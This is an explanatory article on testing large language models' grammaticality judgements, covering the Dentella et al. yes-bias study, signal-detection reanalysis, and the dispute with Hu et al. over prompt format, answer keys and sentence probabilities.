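# Grammaticality judgements by language models: accuracy, consistency and self-report

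## What is being asked when a chatbot is asked whether a sentence is grammatical?

A grammaticality judgement is a decision about whether a string of words is a well-formed sentence of a language. Linguists have built theories of syntax on such judgements since the 1950s, relying mostly on their own intuitions and those of other native speakers. In the early 2020s, researchers began asking for these judgements from large language models, the text-predicting programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. They have treated the answers as evidence about the sentence, the model and human language in general. Their published results conflict, sometimes for the same sentences and models.

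A researcher can test a language model on the sentence "The cats annoys Tim", whose verb doesn't agree with its subject, in three ways. In a yes/no judgement, the researcher asks the model whether the sentence is grammatical. Dentella, Günther and Leivada (2023), in *Systematic testing of three Language Models reveals low language accuracy*, used the wording "Is the following sentence grammatically correct in English?" with three models. In a forced choice, the researcher shows the model the sentence together with "The cats annoy Tim" and asks which is better English. The third way is to give the model both sentences as plain text, without a question, and compare the probabilities it assigns to them. Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, applied all three procedures to the same sentences.

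A metalinguistic prompt is a question to a model about language, such as whether a sentence is grammatical, and the model's answer in words is its verdict. Researchers can also compare the probabilities a model assigns to two sentences, which ranks the sentences but gives no verdict on either. The two methods can give conflicting results for the same model, so a report that a model "judges" a sentence grammatical means little unless the reader knows which method the researcher used.

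### Grammaticality and acceptability

A sentence is grammatical if it conforms to the rules of the language as a linguistic analysis states them. Acceptability is how good the sentence seems to a speaker. Sprouse, Schütze and Almeida (2013), in *A comparison of informal and formal acceptability judgments using a random sample*, treat acceptability as a perception that speakers can report, and grammaticality as one of several things that influence it. They add that speakers have no conscious access to the workings of their mental grammar, so strictly speaking nobody can give a "grammaticality judgement". What people call by that name is a judgement of acceptability.

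"The rat the cat the dog chased killed ate the malt" breaks no grammatical rule. The dog chased the cat, the cat killed the rat, and the rat ate the malt; each clause sits in the middle of another, which linguists call centre embedding. Nearly everyone, linguists included, rejects the sentence at first because it is too complex to take in. Juzek and Häussler (2020), in *Data convergence in syntactic theory and the role of sentence pairs*, contrast it with "The chef who the waiter who the busboy offended frequently admired the musicians", which is missing a verb for "the waiter". Yet in an experiment they cite, people rated this sentence higher than a complete version in which the waiter "appreciated" the chef. Meaning can produce a similar illusion. English speakers tend to accept "More people have been to Russia than I have" but find it incoherent when they try to work out what it compares,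 as Wellwood, Pancheva and colleagues (2018) describe in *The Anatomy of a Comparative Illusion*.

Dentella and colleagues included long centre-embedded sentences, some with all their verbs and others with one missing. They scored answers by the rules of grammar, however hard the sentence was to read. They argue that people judge acceptability, and that fatigue, distraction and the wish to project an identity influence those judgements. A model, they argue, can be informative only about grammaticality and should be at least as consistent as a person. This assumes that nothing in a model has a similar effect to those human factors. But word frequency and sentence length both affect the probabilities a model assigns, and the way chatbots select words adds further variation.

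### Who fixes the right answer

An accuracy score requires an answer key. In most tests the key comes from linguists' analyses, which are settled by what Juzek and Häussler call community agreement. A linguist starts from an intuition and checks it with colleagues and students, then reviewers and later readers object if they judge the sentence differently. This process weeds out many doubtful claims, but it leaves little record of whom the linguist consulted and works poorly for languages that few reviewers speak. Even for English, linguists do not always agree on what belongs to the grammar. Some include a limit on centre embedding in the rules, which would make the rat sentence ungrammatical after all. The asterisk that marks a bad sentence in the literature is also ambiguous, since linguists use it for sentences that are ungrammatical, unacceptable or both.

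The answer key can instead come from the majority of speakers, which makes the test one of acceptability, or from a usage guide like those editors and schoolteachers consult. Most speakers and linguists would accept "Who did you give the book to?", but a strict guide would require "whom" and might reject the final preposition. Dentella and colleagues note that experimenters often tell human participants to go by how they use the language and disregard what counts as correct. Their own question, which they put to the models and to 80 people for comparison, gave no such instruction and used the phrase "grammatically correct", which also appears in style guides. A model that answered "no" to the sentence about the book would be wrong by the linguist's key but right by the guide's.

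### Human judgements and their reliability

Critics have long doubted linguists' judgements about their own examples. Sprouse and colleagues checked such judgements on a large scale. They randomly selected 150 English sentences that linguists had marked as bad in *Linguistic Inquiry*, a leading journal of theoretical syntax, between 2001 and 2010. They matched each sentence with a better counterpart and wrote more pairs until they had eight of each type. The team then recruited 936 people online, 312 for each of three tasks.

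In magnitude estimation, participants see a reference sentence worth 100 points and rate others in proportion to it, so that a sentence twice as good gets 200. On a Likert scale, they rate each sentence from 1 to 7. In the forced choice, they pick the more acceptable sentence in a pair. The forced choice detects small differences best, because participants compare the two sentences directly, but it shows only roughly how large a difference is and can't be used to compare sentences from different pairs.

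In the forced-choice task, participants' preferences matched the published ones in 95% of pairs, with a margin of error of five to six percentage points. Sprouse and colleagues prefer this figure; other combinations of task and statistical test gave 85% to 99%. Eight pairs failed to replicate in the forced choice. In one of them, the linguist had rejected "There is likely a man to appear" and accepted "There is likely to appear a man", but participants preferred the rejected sentence in all three tasks. The linguist may still be right, because untrained readers may misread a sentence whose intended intonation they cannot hear. Where the two methods agree, both could still be mistaken. The figure also applies only to American English and to simple judgements of how good a sentence is, which make up about half of the journal's English data.

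People's ratings of single sentences agree with the linguists' marks less than their preferences within pairs do. Juzek and Häussler drew 100 sentences from the same journal, half of them marked as bad, without looking for counterparts, and analysed ratings from 111 people on a seven-point scale. The instructions separated grammar from sense, so "The storm intentionally broke the window" should get a high rating despite its odd meaning. Ratings for 20 of the 100 sentences fell on the wrong side of the scale's midpoint. Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement on which 1 is perfect and 0 is chance level, was 0.457, which researchers usually call moderate. When Sprouse and colleagues sorted their own sentences singly, just under 10% were misplaced, but they put the dividing line wherever it produced the fewest mismatches. A yes/no question to a chatbot also concerns a single sentence, so a model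 that matched the linguists' marks perfectly would be doing better than human readers do under comparable conditions.

*Quantifying sentence acceptability measures* (Langsford, Perfors and colleagues, 2018) examined how people's judgements of the *Linguistic Inquiry* sentences change when they judge them twice. Participants judged the sentences, worked on a spot-the-difference puzzle, and then judged the same sentences again. Depending on the task and the method of analysis, between 11 and 26 of 150 sentence pairs led to a different statistical conclusion the second time. With a new group of participants, the range was 15 to 28. Every change was between a clear difference and no clear difference, and no pair reversed in the full sample. These conclusions are about groups and don't show how often one person changes a "yes" to a "no", which is the closer comparison to asking a chatbot the same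 question ten times.

### How a chatbot comes to say "yes"

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. The chatbot's software draws one token from this distribution, adds it to the text and repeats the process. After a yes/no question about grammar, much of the probability usually falls on tokens such as "Yes" and "No", and the verdict depends on which token is drawn.

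A setting called temperature controls how the draw works. The software divides the model's raw score for each token by the temperature T before converting the scores into probabilities. This raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to one. Suppose "Yes" has a probability of 0.6 and "No" of 0.4. At T = 1, asking the question ten times will produce about six yeses and four noes. At T = 0.5 the probability of "Yes" rises to 0.69, at T = 2 it falls to 0.55, and as T approaches zero the software picks "Yes" every time. The model is the same in all these cases. Its verdicts can vary even though the underlying probabilities stay fixed, and at a temperature near zero they can be identical even when those probabilities are nearly even. Many recent chatbots also generate reasoning before the answer, and their verdicts then depend on every token drawn in that reasoning.

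The probabilities come from training. Developers first train a base model to predict the next token in a very large body of text. Given a question about grammar, a base model may continue with an answer or with another question, since both occur in text. Instruction tuning then trains the model to follow requests and converse. The early models that Dentella and colleagues tested were tuned by two common methods. The developers of text-davinci-002 trained it further on text that people had written or rated highly. For text-davinci-003 they added reinforcement learning from human feedback, which uses people's ratings of answers to guide training. Such tuning can change how likely "Yes" is to follow a question for reasons unrelated to grammar.

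Researchers who have access to a model's probabilities don't need to sample an answer. In *FreqBLiMP*, White and Arase (2026) add up the probabilities of the variants of "Yes" and "No" as the next token and compute the share that belongs to "Yes". They count a pair of sentences as correct if this share is higher for the grammatical one, which can happen even when "Yes" is the more likely answer to both. Most commercial models don't provide the necessary probabilities, as Song and colleagues point out, so researchers studying those models often have only the written answers to work with.

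### The probability of a sentence

The same next-token probabilities also give the probability of a whole sentence. One multiplies the probability of the first token by that of the second given the first, then by that of the third given the first two, and so on to the end. The product soon becomes minute, so researchers add logarithms instead. For a sentence s consisting of the tokens x₁ to xₙ, the formula is:

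log P(s) = log p(x₁) + log p(x₂ | x₁) + … + log p(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

The vertical bar means "given". The negative of this sum is the sentence's surprisal: the less probable the sentence, the higher its surprisal.

If each word in the two sentences about the cats is treated as one token, the terms for "The" and "cats" are identical and cancel when one log probability is subtracted from the other. This leaves log p(annoy | The cats) minus log p(annoys | The cats), plus any difference the verb makes to the log probabilities of "Tim" and the full stop. The model passes on this pair if the total is positive.

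A sentence's probability on its own is much weaker evidence of whether it is grammatical. Each additional token multiplies the probability by a number below one, and rare words lower it sharply, so "The cats annoys Tim" may well be more probable than a grammatical thirty-word sentence on an obscure subject. Warstadt, Parrish and colleagues (2019), whose *BLiMP* is the source of the pair about the cats, note that there is no generally accepted way to turn such probabilities into yes-or-no judgements. They instead use minimal pairs, which are two sentences of nearly the same length and vocabulary that differ in one feature, making one grammatical and the other not. Researchers disagree about whether probability is a fair measure even for these pairs.

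### The test sentences

BLiMP, the Benchmark of Linguistic Minimal Pairs, is a standard test set for English. It has 67 types of minimal pair with 1,000 pairs of each, grouped into 12 grammatical phenomena. Five of the phenomena give an idea of the range:

| Phenomenon | Grammatical | Ungrammatical | Rule at issue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject-verb agreement | These casseroles disgust Kayla. | These casseroles disgusts Kayla. | A plural subject needs a plural verb |
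| Argument structure | Rose wasn't disturbing Mark. | Rose wasn't boasting Mark. | "Boast" does not take a person as its object |
| Negative polarity | The truck has clearly tipped over. | The truck has ever tipped over. | "Ever" needs a negative or similar context |
| Islands | Which bikes is John fixing? | Which is John fixing bikes? | "Which" cannot move away from its noun |
| Quantifiers | No boy knew fewer than six guys. | No boy knew at most six guys. | "At most" cannot stand under a negation |

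Warstadt and colleagues generated the pairs by computer, using templates written by linguists and a vocabulary of more than 3,000 items. They then showed five pairs of each type to 20 people, who had to choose one sentence from each pair. The majority chose the sentence labelled grammatical in 96.4% of cases, and individuals did so in 88.6%. A type stayed in the set only if the majority agreed with the label on at least four of the five pairs, and two types failed. The labels therefore reflect the linguists' analysis, filtered by the majority judgements of speakers.

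The team gives *Sam ran around some glaciers* as an example of the odd sentences that templates can produce. They argue that both sentences in a pair are equally odd, so the oddity cannot explain a difference between them. *Evaluating Neural Language Models as Cognitive Models of Language Acquisition* (2023) objects that the sentences are often implausible and have little structural variety. The team's argument answers the first objection only when the test compares two sentences. In a yes/no judgement, a model may answer "no" because the sentence is odd, even if it is grammatical. The argument does not address the lack of variety, since a thousand pairs from one template all test much the same pattern. The vocabulary is also mostly common, and White and Arase regenerated all 67 types with rarer words, producing sentences such as "These enterprisers were lugged by the gasman".

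The other source researchers use is a set of sentences from *Linguistic Inquiry*. These come from current disputes in syntax, whereas BLiMP mostly uses textbook contrasts, and they cover about 150 constructions with only a few examples of each. Song and colleagues combined the two sources, taking 670 pairs from BLiMP, ten of each type, and 378 pairs from the journal. They limited the journal pairs to those whose sentences differ by a single word.

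## What did the first large test of chatbot verdicts find?

The first large test of chatbot verdicts appeared in *PNAS* in December 2023. Dentella and colleagues asked three OpenAI models whether each of 80 English sentences was grammatical, and repeated each question ten times, for a total of 2,400 verdicts. The verdicts were right 57% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. About three quarters of them were "yes", and the models often changed their answers when the researchers repeated a question. Newer models do better on these sentences, and a second team drew the opposite conclusion from the same sentences.

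In an earlier, smaller study, *Testing AI performance on less frequent aspects of language reveals insensitivity*, Dentella, Murphy and colleagues (2023) put the same question to text-davinci-002, a version of OpenAI's GPT-3, about a handful of unusual sentences. The model accepted "More people have been to Russia than I have", an illusory comparison that also fools people. It rejected "Fish fishermen catch eat worms", which is grammatical (the fish that fishermen catch eat worms), and then offered the identical sentence as a correction. There were too few sentences to tell whether such mistakes came from the rare constructions or from a general tendency to give one answer. The larger test could separate these explanations because exactly half of its sentences were grammatical.

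### Sentences and procedure

The sentences cover eight grammatical phenomena, with five grammatical and five ungrammatical sentences for each. Dentella and colleagues chose phenomena that a reader can judge without context, most of which also occur regularly in the models' own output. Several come from earlier experiments on sentences that people misjudge. *Language in vivo vs. in silico* (Dentella, Günther and Leivada, 2024), a follow-up that reused half of the sentences, gives examples of four phenomena. The table shows one ungrammatical sentence for each of the eight. The examples for plural attraction, intrusive resumption and adjective order are illustrations; the other five come from the test, some shortened.

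| Phenomenon | Ungrammatical sentence | What is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Plural attraction | The key to the cabinets are rusty. | The verb agrees with "cabinets" instead of "key" |
| Anaphora | The paranoid foreman who supervised the coal miners presumably saved themselves … | "Themselves" is plural, "foreman" singular |
| Centre embedding | The trophy that the athlete who the restaurant had hired … was stolen later. | "The athlete" has no verb, such as "won" |
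| Comparatives | Last month more couples had their second child than Sandra's sister did. | "More couples" needs a plural group to compare with |
| Intrusive resumption | This is the book that I bought it. | "It" fills a place that should stay empty |
| Negative polarity | The lawyers that no businessmen respected have ever received criticism … | "No" is inside the relative clause, too deep to permit "ever" |
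| Order of adjectives | She bought a wooden large table. | Size should come before material |
| Order of adverbs | Gary still perhaps drives to work. | "Perhaps" should come before "still" |

The centre-embedded sentences are awkward test items because they are hard to read and because some use a disputed "who". Dentella and colleagues labelled as grammatical one that mentions a child "who the lawnmower had startled", though they concede that a stickler would demand "whom". Others of this type have the same "who", so a model might have rejected them because of that word rather than the embedding.

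The team tested text-davinci-002 (davinci2 in the study) in November 2022, its successor text-davinci-003 (davinci3) in January 2023 and ChatGPT in February 2023, all on default settings. The researchers presented the sentences from all eight phenomena mixed together in random order, used the same wording for every question and collected 800 verdicts from each model.

For comparison, 80 native speakers of English judged the same sentences online. Each person saw the ten sentences for one phenomenon ten times each, along with ten very easy attention checks, such as "Red is new door the". They pressed C for correct or N for not correct, and half of them finished within about nine minutes. The researchers excluded another 14 people who failed the attention checks.

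### Accuracy and the yes-bias

Mean accuracy was 0.590 for davinci2, 0.556 for davinci3 and 0.570 for ChatGPT. The overall mean of 0.572 was significantly above chance, and the three models did not differ significantly from one another.

These averages combine much higher scores on grammatical sentences with scores no better than chance on ungrammatical ones. The gap arose because the models had a yes-bias, a tendency to answer "yes" whatever the sentence. Davinci2 answered "yes" 60.0% of the time, ChatGPT 75% and davinci3 89.1%, although "yes" was the right answer for half of the sentences. A program that always printed "yes" would score 100% on the grammatical sentences, 0% on the ungrammatical ones and 50% overall.

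For every phenomenon, accuracy was lower on ungrammatical sentences than on grammatical ones, and it exceeded chance only for plural attraction. Dentella and colleagues suggest that a model can get agreement right from words that often occur together, without working out the structure of the sentence. Among the grammatical sentences, those with centre embedding were the hardest, with accuracy only at chance despite the yes-bias.

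A yes-bias can also inflate a model's score if "yes" is the correct answer more often than "no". *Swedish Medical LLM Benchmark* reports this effect on one set of medical questions, where many models leaned towards "yes" or "maybe" and gained from it because a disproportionate share of the correct answers were "yes". Newer models had a weaker yes-bias and scored lower as a result. The equal split in the grammar test prevents this inflation.

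Dentella and colleagues offer two possible causes of the bias and call both speculation. The models may fall back on "yes" when the answer is unclear, or the bias may come from training text, in which grammatical English vastly outnumbers ungrammatical English. *Artificial Intelligence applications do not understand the limits of grammar like humans*, a popular summary from ICREA, a Catalan research institution to which Leivada belongs, omits this caution and describes the bias as a default strategy of answering "yes". The verdicts show only how often the models gave each answer. A comparison of two models suggests that training on human feedback may matter, though two are too few to settle the cause. Davinci3 was built by adding such training to davinci2, and its share of "yes" answers was 29 percentage points higher.

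### Separating sensitivity from bias

A model may have low accuracy on ungrammatical sentences because it cannot distinguish them from grammatical ones, or because it can to some extent but answers "yes" too readily. Psychologists separate these two explanations with d' (pronounced "d prime"), a measure from signal detection theory. The theory assumes that each sentence produces an impression of how good it is, that the impressions for each kind of sentence form a bell curve, and that a judge answers "yes" whenever the impression exceeds some cut-off. Sensitivity, or d', is the distance between the centres of the two curves in standard deviations, and bias is the position of the cut-off. A judge with a very low cut-off will accept almost everything, even if the curves are far apart.

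The calculation requires the share of "yes" answers to grammatical sentences, H, and to ungrammatical sentences, F. Both follow from the published rates, because the two kinds of sentence were equally numerous:

share of "yes" answers = (H + F) / 2

accuracy = (H + 1 − F) / 2

Solving for H and F gives:

H = share of "yes" answers + accuracy − 0.5

F = share of "yes" answers − accuracy + 0.5

For davinci3, H is 0.891 + 0.556 − 0.5 = 0.947, and F is 0.891 − 0.556 + 0.5 = 0.835. The model therefore said "yes" to about 94.7% of the grammatical sentences and 83.5% of the ungrammatical ones.

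The next step is to convert each share into a z-score, the point on a standard bell curve that has that share of the area to its left. The z-score of 0.947 is about 1.62 and that of 0.835 is about 0.97. Subtracting the second from the first gives a d' of about 0.64. The usual measure of bias, c, is the average of the two z-scores with its sign reversed. It is zero for an unbiased judge and negative for one that leans towards "yes". For davinci3 it is about −1.3, a strong bias towards "yes".

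In the table below, the first two columns of figures are published and the others are computed from them.

| Model | "Yes" answers | Accuracy | "Yes" to grammatical | "Yes" to ungrammatical | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| davinci2 | 60.0% | 0.590 | 69.0% | 51.0% | 0.47 | −0.26 |
| davinci3 | 89.1% | 0.556 | 94.7% | 83.5% | 0.64 | −1.30 |
| ChatGPT | 75% | 0.570 | 82% | 68% | 0.45 | −0.69 |

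Davinci3 has the highest d' but the lowest accuracy, because its bias leads to so many wrong answers. With the same sensitivity and no bias, it would have been right about 63% of the time. The order of the models matters little, though. Dentella and colleagues calculated d' separately for each phenomenon and model, obtained an estimate of 0.63 and found no difference between the three models.

A d' of this size is low but not zero. All three models accepted ungrammatical sentences less often than grammatical ones, by 11 to 18 percentage points. The finding that no model beat chance on ungrammatical sentences is weaker evidence than it appears, because any judge that accepts more than half of them will fail that test, however well it separates them from grammatical ones.

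### Ten answers to the same question

The repetitions allowed the team to measure stability, which is whether a model gives the same verdict when the identical prompt is repeated. They used two measures. An oscillation is a change from the previous answer to the same sentence, so ten answers can contain up to nine. Deviations are the answers that belong to the less frequent option, of which there can be at most five. Dentella and colleagues illustrate the difference with four sequences, in which Y stands for "yes" and N for "no":

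| Ten answers | Oscillations | Deviations |
|---|---|---|
| YYYYYYYYYN | 1 | 1 |
| YYYYNYYYYY | 2 | 1 |
| YYYYYNNNNN | 1 | 5 |
| YNYNYNYNYN | 9 | 5 |

The last two sequences both contain five yeses and five noes. In YYYYYNNNNN the answer changes only once, as it might if a judge had noticed a mistake. In YNYNYNYNYN it changes every time. Both sequences have the same number of deviations, so only the number of oscillations distinguishes them.

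The models' answers changed from one repetition to the next in roughly a fifth of cases, and on average 1.84 answers in ten differed from the more frequent answer. Davinci3 was the most stable and davinci2 the least. Dentella and colleagues point out that davinci3's stability very probably reflects its bias. If a model answers "yes" at random nine times in ten, whatever the sentence, two successive answers will differ only 18% of the time, so high stability doesn't show that a model is applying a rule.

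For davinci2 on ungrammatical sentences, one answer did not help to predict the next. The estimated number of deviations was between 2.83 and 3.77. In ten tosses of a fair coin, the rarer side comes up 3.77 times on average, which matches the upper end of the estimate, so any preference for one answer may have been slight. Dentella and colleagues conclude that the model still tended to prefer one answer, but they wrongly compare the estimate with the maximum of five, which ten fair tosses rarely reach.

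Taking the majority of the ten answers, a natural remedy for instability, made the yes-bias worse. Dentella and colleagues found that it raised the share of "yes" answers from 74.7% to 85.0%. Accuracy rose on grammatical sentences, where davinci3 reached 100%, and fell on ungrammatical ones. Voting removes random variation around a model's usual answer, which helps only if that answer is right. Suppose a model says "yes" to a sentence seven times out of ten. The majority verdict is "yes", so accuracy rises from 70% to 100% if the sentence is grammatical and falls from 30% to 0% if it is not.

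The team found no general improvement in the models' accuracy or stability as it repeated the questions. ChatGPT seemed to get somewhat better on ungrammatical sentences, while davinci3 answered "yes" more and more often. A model's parameters do not change between questions, so it can benefit from earlier questions only if they remain part of the text it receives.

### The human participants

People were about as accurate as the models on grammatical sentences. On ungrammatical ones they were more stable and far more accurate, scoring well above chance. The follow-up by Dentella and colleagues gives figures for four of the phenomena, which the team chose because they were difficult for models. On these, people were right 76.1% of the time, changed their answer in 9.6% of cases and gave 0.81 deviating answers per sentence. An accuracy of 76.1% requires a d' of at least 1.4, more than twice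 the figure for davinci3 on the full set.

The comparison is not quite even, because each participant repeatedly saw ten sentences of one type, half of them with the same kind of flaw, while the models got all eight types mixed together. Seeing the same kind of flaw repeatedly would make it easier to spot. People became more accurate and more stable over the repetitions, and at the first presentation their stability did not differ significantly from the models'. Some of the human advantage may therefore come from practice with a single construction.

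People did not always agree with the answer key either. Hu, Mahowald and colleagues (2024), in *Language models align with human judgments on key grammatical constructions*, re-examined the human data and found an accuracy of only 47.1% on centre embedding. Participants also accepted sentences such as "Gary still perhaps drives to work", which the key labels ungrammatical, in 43% of their judgements. On anaphora, one group of participants followed the labels and the other accepted every sentence. Dentella and colleagues attribute human errors to fatigue, distraction and some variation between speakers. Variation better explains the anaphora results, since many English speakers use "themselves" for one person and so the sentence about the foreman is grammatical for them.

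### Conclusions about models as theories of language

Some researchers had proposed that language models could serve as theories of human language, and Dentella and colleagues designed their test with this in mind. They argue that such a theory must at least separate a language's possible sentences from impossible ones, which linguists call observational adequacy. People who have learned a rule apply it consistently and recognise violations, so a model that has learned the rule should do the same. The three models did not, and the team concluded that language models at that stage of development could not serve as cognitive models of human language capacity.

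The researchers connect the failure with the linguist Noam Chomsky's 1957 argument that whether a sentence is grammatical does not depend on whether it occurs in a collection of texts or how likely anyone is to say it. Language models learn from these two things. The researchers add that the models had an advantage over children because they had received human feedback about bad sentences, while children are rarely told which sentences are wrong. This advantage is doubtful, since such feedback mostly concerns how useful an answer is and may contain little information about grammar.

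Dentella and colleagues anticipated the objection that the models might not have understood the question. They replied that chatbots display a warning when they cannot carry out a request, and that no warnings appeared. This is weak evidence, since a chatbot can misinterpret a question and still answer fluently. They argued more convincingly that if critics may dismiss as unsuitable any test that works for people but that models fail, nothing could count against the claim that models have human-like abilities. This leaves open whether a model could have learned a rule and still answer questions about it badly, as the second team later argued.

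In *Evaluating the Language Abilities of Large Language Models vs. Humans* (2024), Leivada, Dentella and Günther explain that their 2023 paper claimed only that the tested models could not recognise the limits of grammar as well as people do, on these phenomena and in this task. They had not claimed that language models are bad at language, or that failure on this task predicts failure on others. The results support the narrower claim. However, the 2023 paper goes further in one place, suggesting that the models had learned neither the relevant rules of grammar nor the meanings of words. Verdicts only slightly better than chance, from models that mostly answered "yes", are not enough to establish that.

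## Why did a second team draw the opposite conclusion from the same sentences?

Hu and colleagues, five researchers at American universities, posted a short response on 6 February 2024, eight weeks after the study by Dentella and colleagues appeared. They reused the study's 80 sentences and concluded that language models have "strong and human-like grammatical generalization capabilities". *PNAS* published the response that August. Leivada, Günther and Dentella (2024) replied for the original team the same day in *Reply to Hu et al*, objecting that the response held models to a different standard from people. They had made the same argument at greater length in *Biolinguistics* in April.

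The teams disagree less about the facts than their conclusions suggest. Both found that davinci2 and davinci3, the two older models both tested, give verdicts little better than chance. Hu and colleagues reached a different conclusion mainly because they added two newer models and compared sentence probabilities in the older ones. They also changed the answer format and questioned the answer key, and the original team then questioned Hu and colleagues' scoring.

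### The answer format

In the original study, the models could answer freely, and the researchers then sorted the replies into "yes" and "no". The human participants could only press C or N. Hu and colleagues gave the models almost exactly the text the participants had seen on screen, ending with "Respond with C if it is correct, and N if it is not correct". With this prompt, the yes-bias disappeared in davinci3 and was absent from GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4. Only davinci2 still had it.

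This is a large change for davinci3, which had accepted more than four fifths of the ungrammatical sentences when asked the open question. A bias that vanishes when the researcher asks for a different letter depends on both the model and the question, so it is little evidence about the model's grammar. The bias may vanish because replies in conversation commonly begin with "Yes" but not with a bare "C".

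Yet davinci3 still judged grammaticality poorly. The yes-bias explains why its errors fell mostly on ungrammatical sentences, but removing the bias alone could have raised its accuracy only modestly, and Hu's team describes that accuracy as still near chance.

Leivada and colleagues answer that such differences in format "come with the territory" when comparing people with software, and that the models did not follow the instruction anyway. They add that if Hu's team believes pressing a button makes people more accurate, it should repeat the human experiment with a text box, and they predict the same results. That would be a useful control, but it would test how the format affects people, whereas the response had shown an effect on models. The models also generally did follow the instruction, since Hu's team could read a C or an N in about 96% of the replies from the two davinci models.

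### Replies that were neither C nor N

The remaining 4% of replies fitted neither letter, and Hu and colleagues treated them as missing data. One was "The teacher is going to teach a lesson on the Civil War". The original team, Leivada and colleagues, found another odd reply in the raw data, "I will be meeting with John and Karen C", which Hu's team had counted as a correct C. Leivada's team doubts that anyone would accept such an answer from a human participant and would score both replies as errors.

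The choice has little effect on the totals. Counting 4% of replies as wrong instead of leaving them out multiplies a model's accuracy by 0.96, so 55% becomes just under 53%. Rescoring replies like the one about John and Karen would lower the figure a little more. Leivada and colleagues report that after recoding, people are more accurate than davinci2 and davinci3, and they present this as a replication of their main finding. But those two models were already near chance before the recoding. The critics accept that GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 do better, though they note that GPT-4 once called a sentence both correct and incorrect.

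Whether to leave out a stray reply or count it as an error depends on the purpose of the score, but neither purpose justifies counting it as correct. The "C" after the sentence about John and Karen may well be a judgement of that sentence, which the model had made up. If so, it contains no information about the test sentence, and a researcher testing whether the model can tell good sentences from bad should leave it out, while one testing whether the model can do the task as people do should count it as an error.

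Coding matters far more when the replies are long. Dentella, Günther and three co-authors later ran a test of comprehension, in which models read statements about who had hugged or laughed at whom and then answered a question about them. In *A Suite of LMs Comprehend Puzzle Statements*, Rakshit, Hu and colleagues (2026) recruited 350 people to rescore the test's 840 open-ended replies. The researchers changed a score only if at least 80% of a reply's raters disagreed with it. This changed 191 replies from wrong to right and 54 from right to wrong, a net gain for the models of 16 percentage points. At least one of the original scores was clearly a mistake. The text stated that Molly had laughed at Andrew and the model answered that she had, but the coders marked the answer wrong. Two of the researchers who ran the rescoring had been on Hu's earlier team and so were party to the dispute, but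 the raters were not.

### The answer key

Hu and colleagues argue that speakers differ and that departures from the key were not simply mistakes. They cite the participants' split over singular "themselves" and the adverb orders that participants accepted 43% of the time. If inattention had caused the split, it would have affected only the people who accepted every sentence, and always in the same direction. However, only ten people judged each phenomenon.

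Leivada and colleagues hold that grammaticality is not a matter of degree, because a sentence either breaks a rule or doesn't. But speakers can differ in their rules, so a sentence can be fully grammatical for one person and fully ungrammatical for another. An answer key with one label per sentence must then be wrong for one of them.

A more tolerant answer key would raise the older models' scores without making them better judges. Suppose researchers relabeled the five sentences with singular "themselves" as grammatical, and davinci3 had accepted these at the same rate as other ungrammatical sentences, 83.5%. Its accuracy on the original test would rise from 55.6% to about 59.8%. But 45 of the 80 sentences would count as grammatical, so a program that always answered "yes" would score 56.3% instead of 50%. Davinci3's lead over that program would shrink from 5.6 percentage points to 3.5.

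The answer key matters more when the question is whether models resemble people. Rakshit and colleagues asked 120 people to rate seven sentences on a scale from 1 to 7. The sentences were new versions of types that critics, including members of the original team, had used to show that GPT-3 fails at grammar. Most were hard to process or contained errors that people often overlook. The participants' average ratings conflicted with the linguists' labels on six of the seven. Rakshit's team counted any average above 3.5 as "grammatical", although the scale's midpoint is 4, which may have changed the result for a borderline sentence.

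GPT-4o's ratings of the same sentences had a correlation of 0.60 with the human averages, though with only seven sentences a correlation of that size could easily arise by chance. The correlation was 0.89 when the prompt told the model to answer as a "usage-based" linguist, one who regards grammar as a skill learned from use. When the prompt told it to answer as an expert in generative syntax, the school that defines grammatical sentences as those the formal rules can produce, its judgements matched the linguists' labels on five of the seven. The same model can therefore give judgements that fit either the human averages or the linguists' labels, depending on the role it is given, so researchers have to decide which it should match.

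### Newer models and leaked sentences

GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 were more accurate than the human participants when tested with the C/N prompt and scored against the original labels. Leivada and colleagues call this the strongest argument in the response, but they reply that better knowledge of grammar is only one possible cause. The sentences were already online, and people had discussed them on social media, by the time Hu's team ran its tests, so they might have entered the models' training data.

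The dates allow for a leak, as the study appeared in December 2023 and the response followed in February. Whether one was possible depends on when the training data of the tested versions ended, and the response identifies them only as GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4. A leak would also have to include the labels to be of much use, since a list of sentences alone doesn't show which ones are ungrammatical. Several of the sentences came from experiments that linguists had published years before, and davinci2 and davinci3 could have been trained on those too, but if so, it did not help them much.

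Writing new sentences of the same types would test the objection directly, because a model that had memorised the old ones should do worse on the new ones. Rakshit and colleagues took this precaution with their seven sentences. Hu and Frank (2024), in *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, reused old material. They argued that a leak should help both methods about equally, since they were comparing two ways of testing the same model. That defence doesn't apply here, because the claim is that a model's score exceeds a human one.

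The response also does not establish how much of the newer models' success came from the model version and how much from the answer format. GPT-3.5 Turbo is a close relative of the ChatGPT that scored 57% in February 2023, but Hu's team tested it only with the new format, so both the version and the format had changed. The davinci results suggest that the model mattered more, since those models scored near chance even with the new format.

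A score above the human one fits poorly with the response's title, *Language models align with human judgments on key grammatical constructions*. To beat people on the original answer key, a model has to reject sentences that many of them accept, and Hu's team had just argued that those people were not mistaken. Leivada and colleagues similarly argue that models that outperform people do not behave like them. The result is better evidence that GPT-4 can apply the linguists' rules than that it judges sentences as people do. *Large language models have learned to use language* (2025), a later commentary by a member of Hu's team, describes the result as superiority in judging "normative grammaticality".

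### Probabilities in place of verdicts

The older models did best on a different measure. Hu and colleagues wrote a counterpart for each of the 80 sentences to form minimal pairs, then compared the probabilities that davinci2 and davinci3 assigned to the two sentences in each pair. Both models gave the grammatical sentence the higher probability in all or nearly all pairs for every phenomenon except centre embedding.

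Hu's team treats the exception as a further resemblance to people, who were right only 47.1% of the time on centre embedding. But the ungrammatical sentences of this type lack a verb, so a model might prefer them partly because they are shorter. In the pairs for intrusive resumption, the ungrammatical sentence contains an extra pronoun, so length favours the grammatical sentence.

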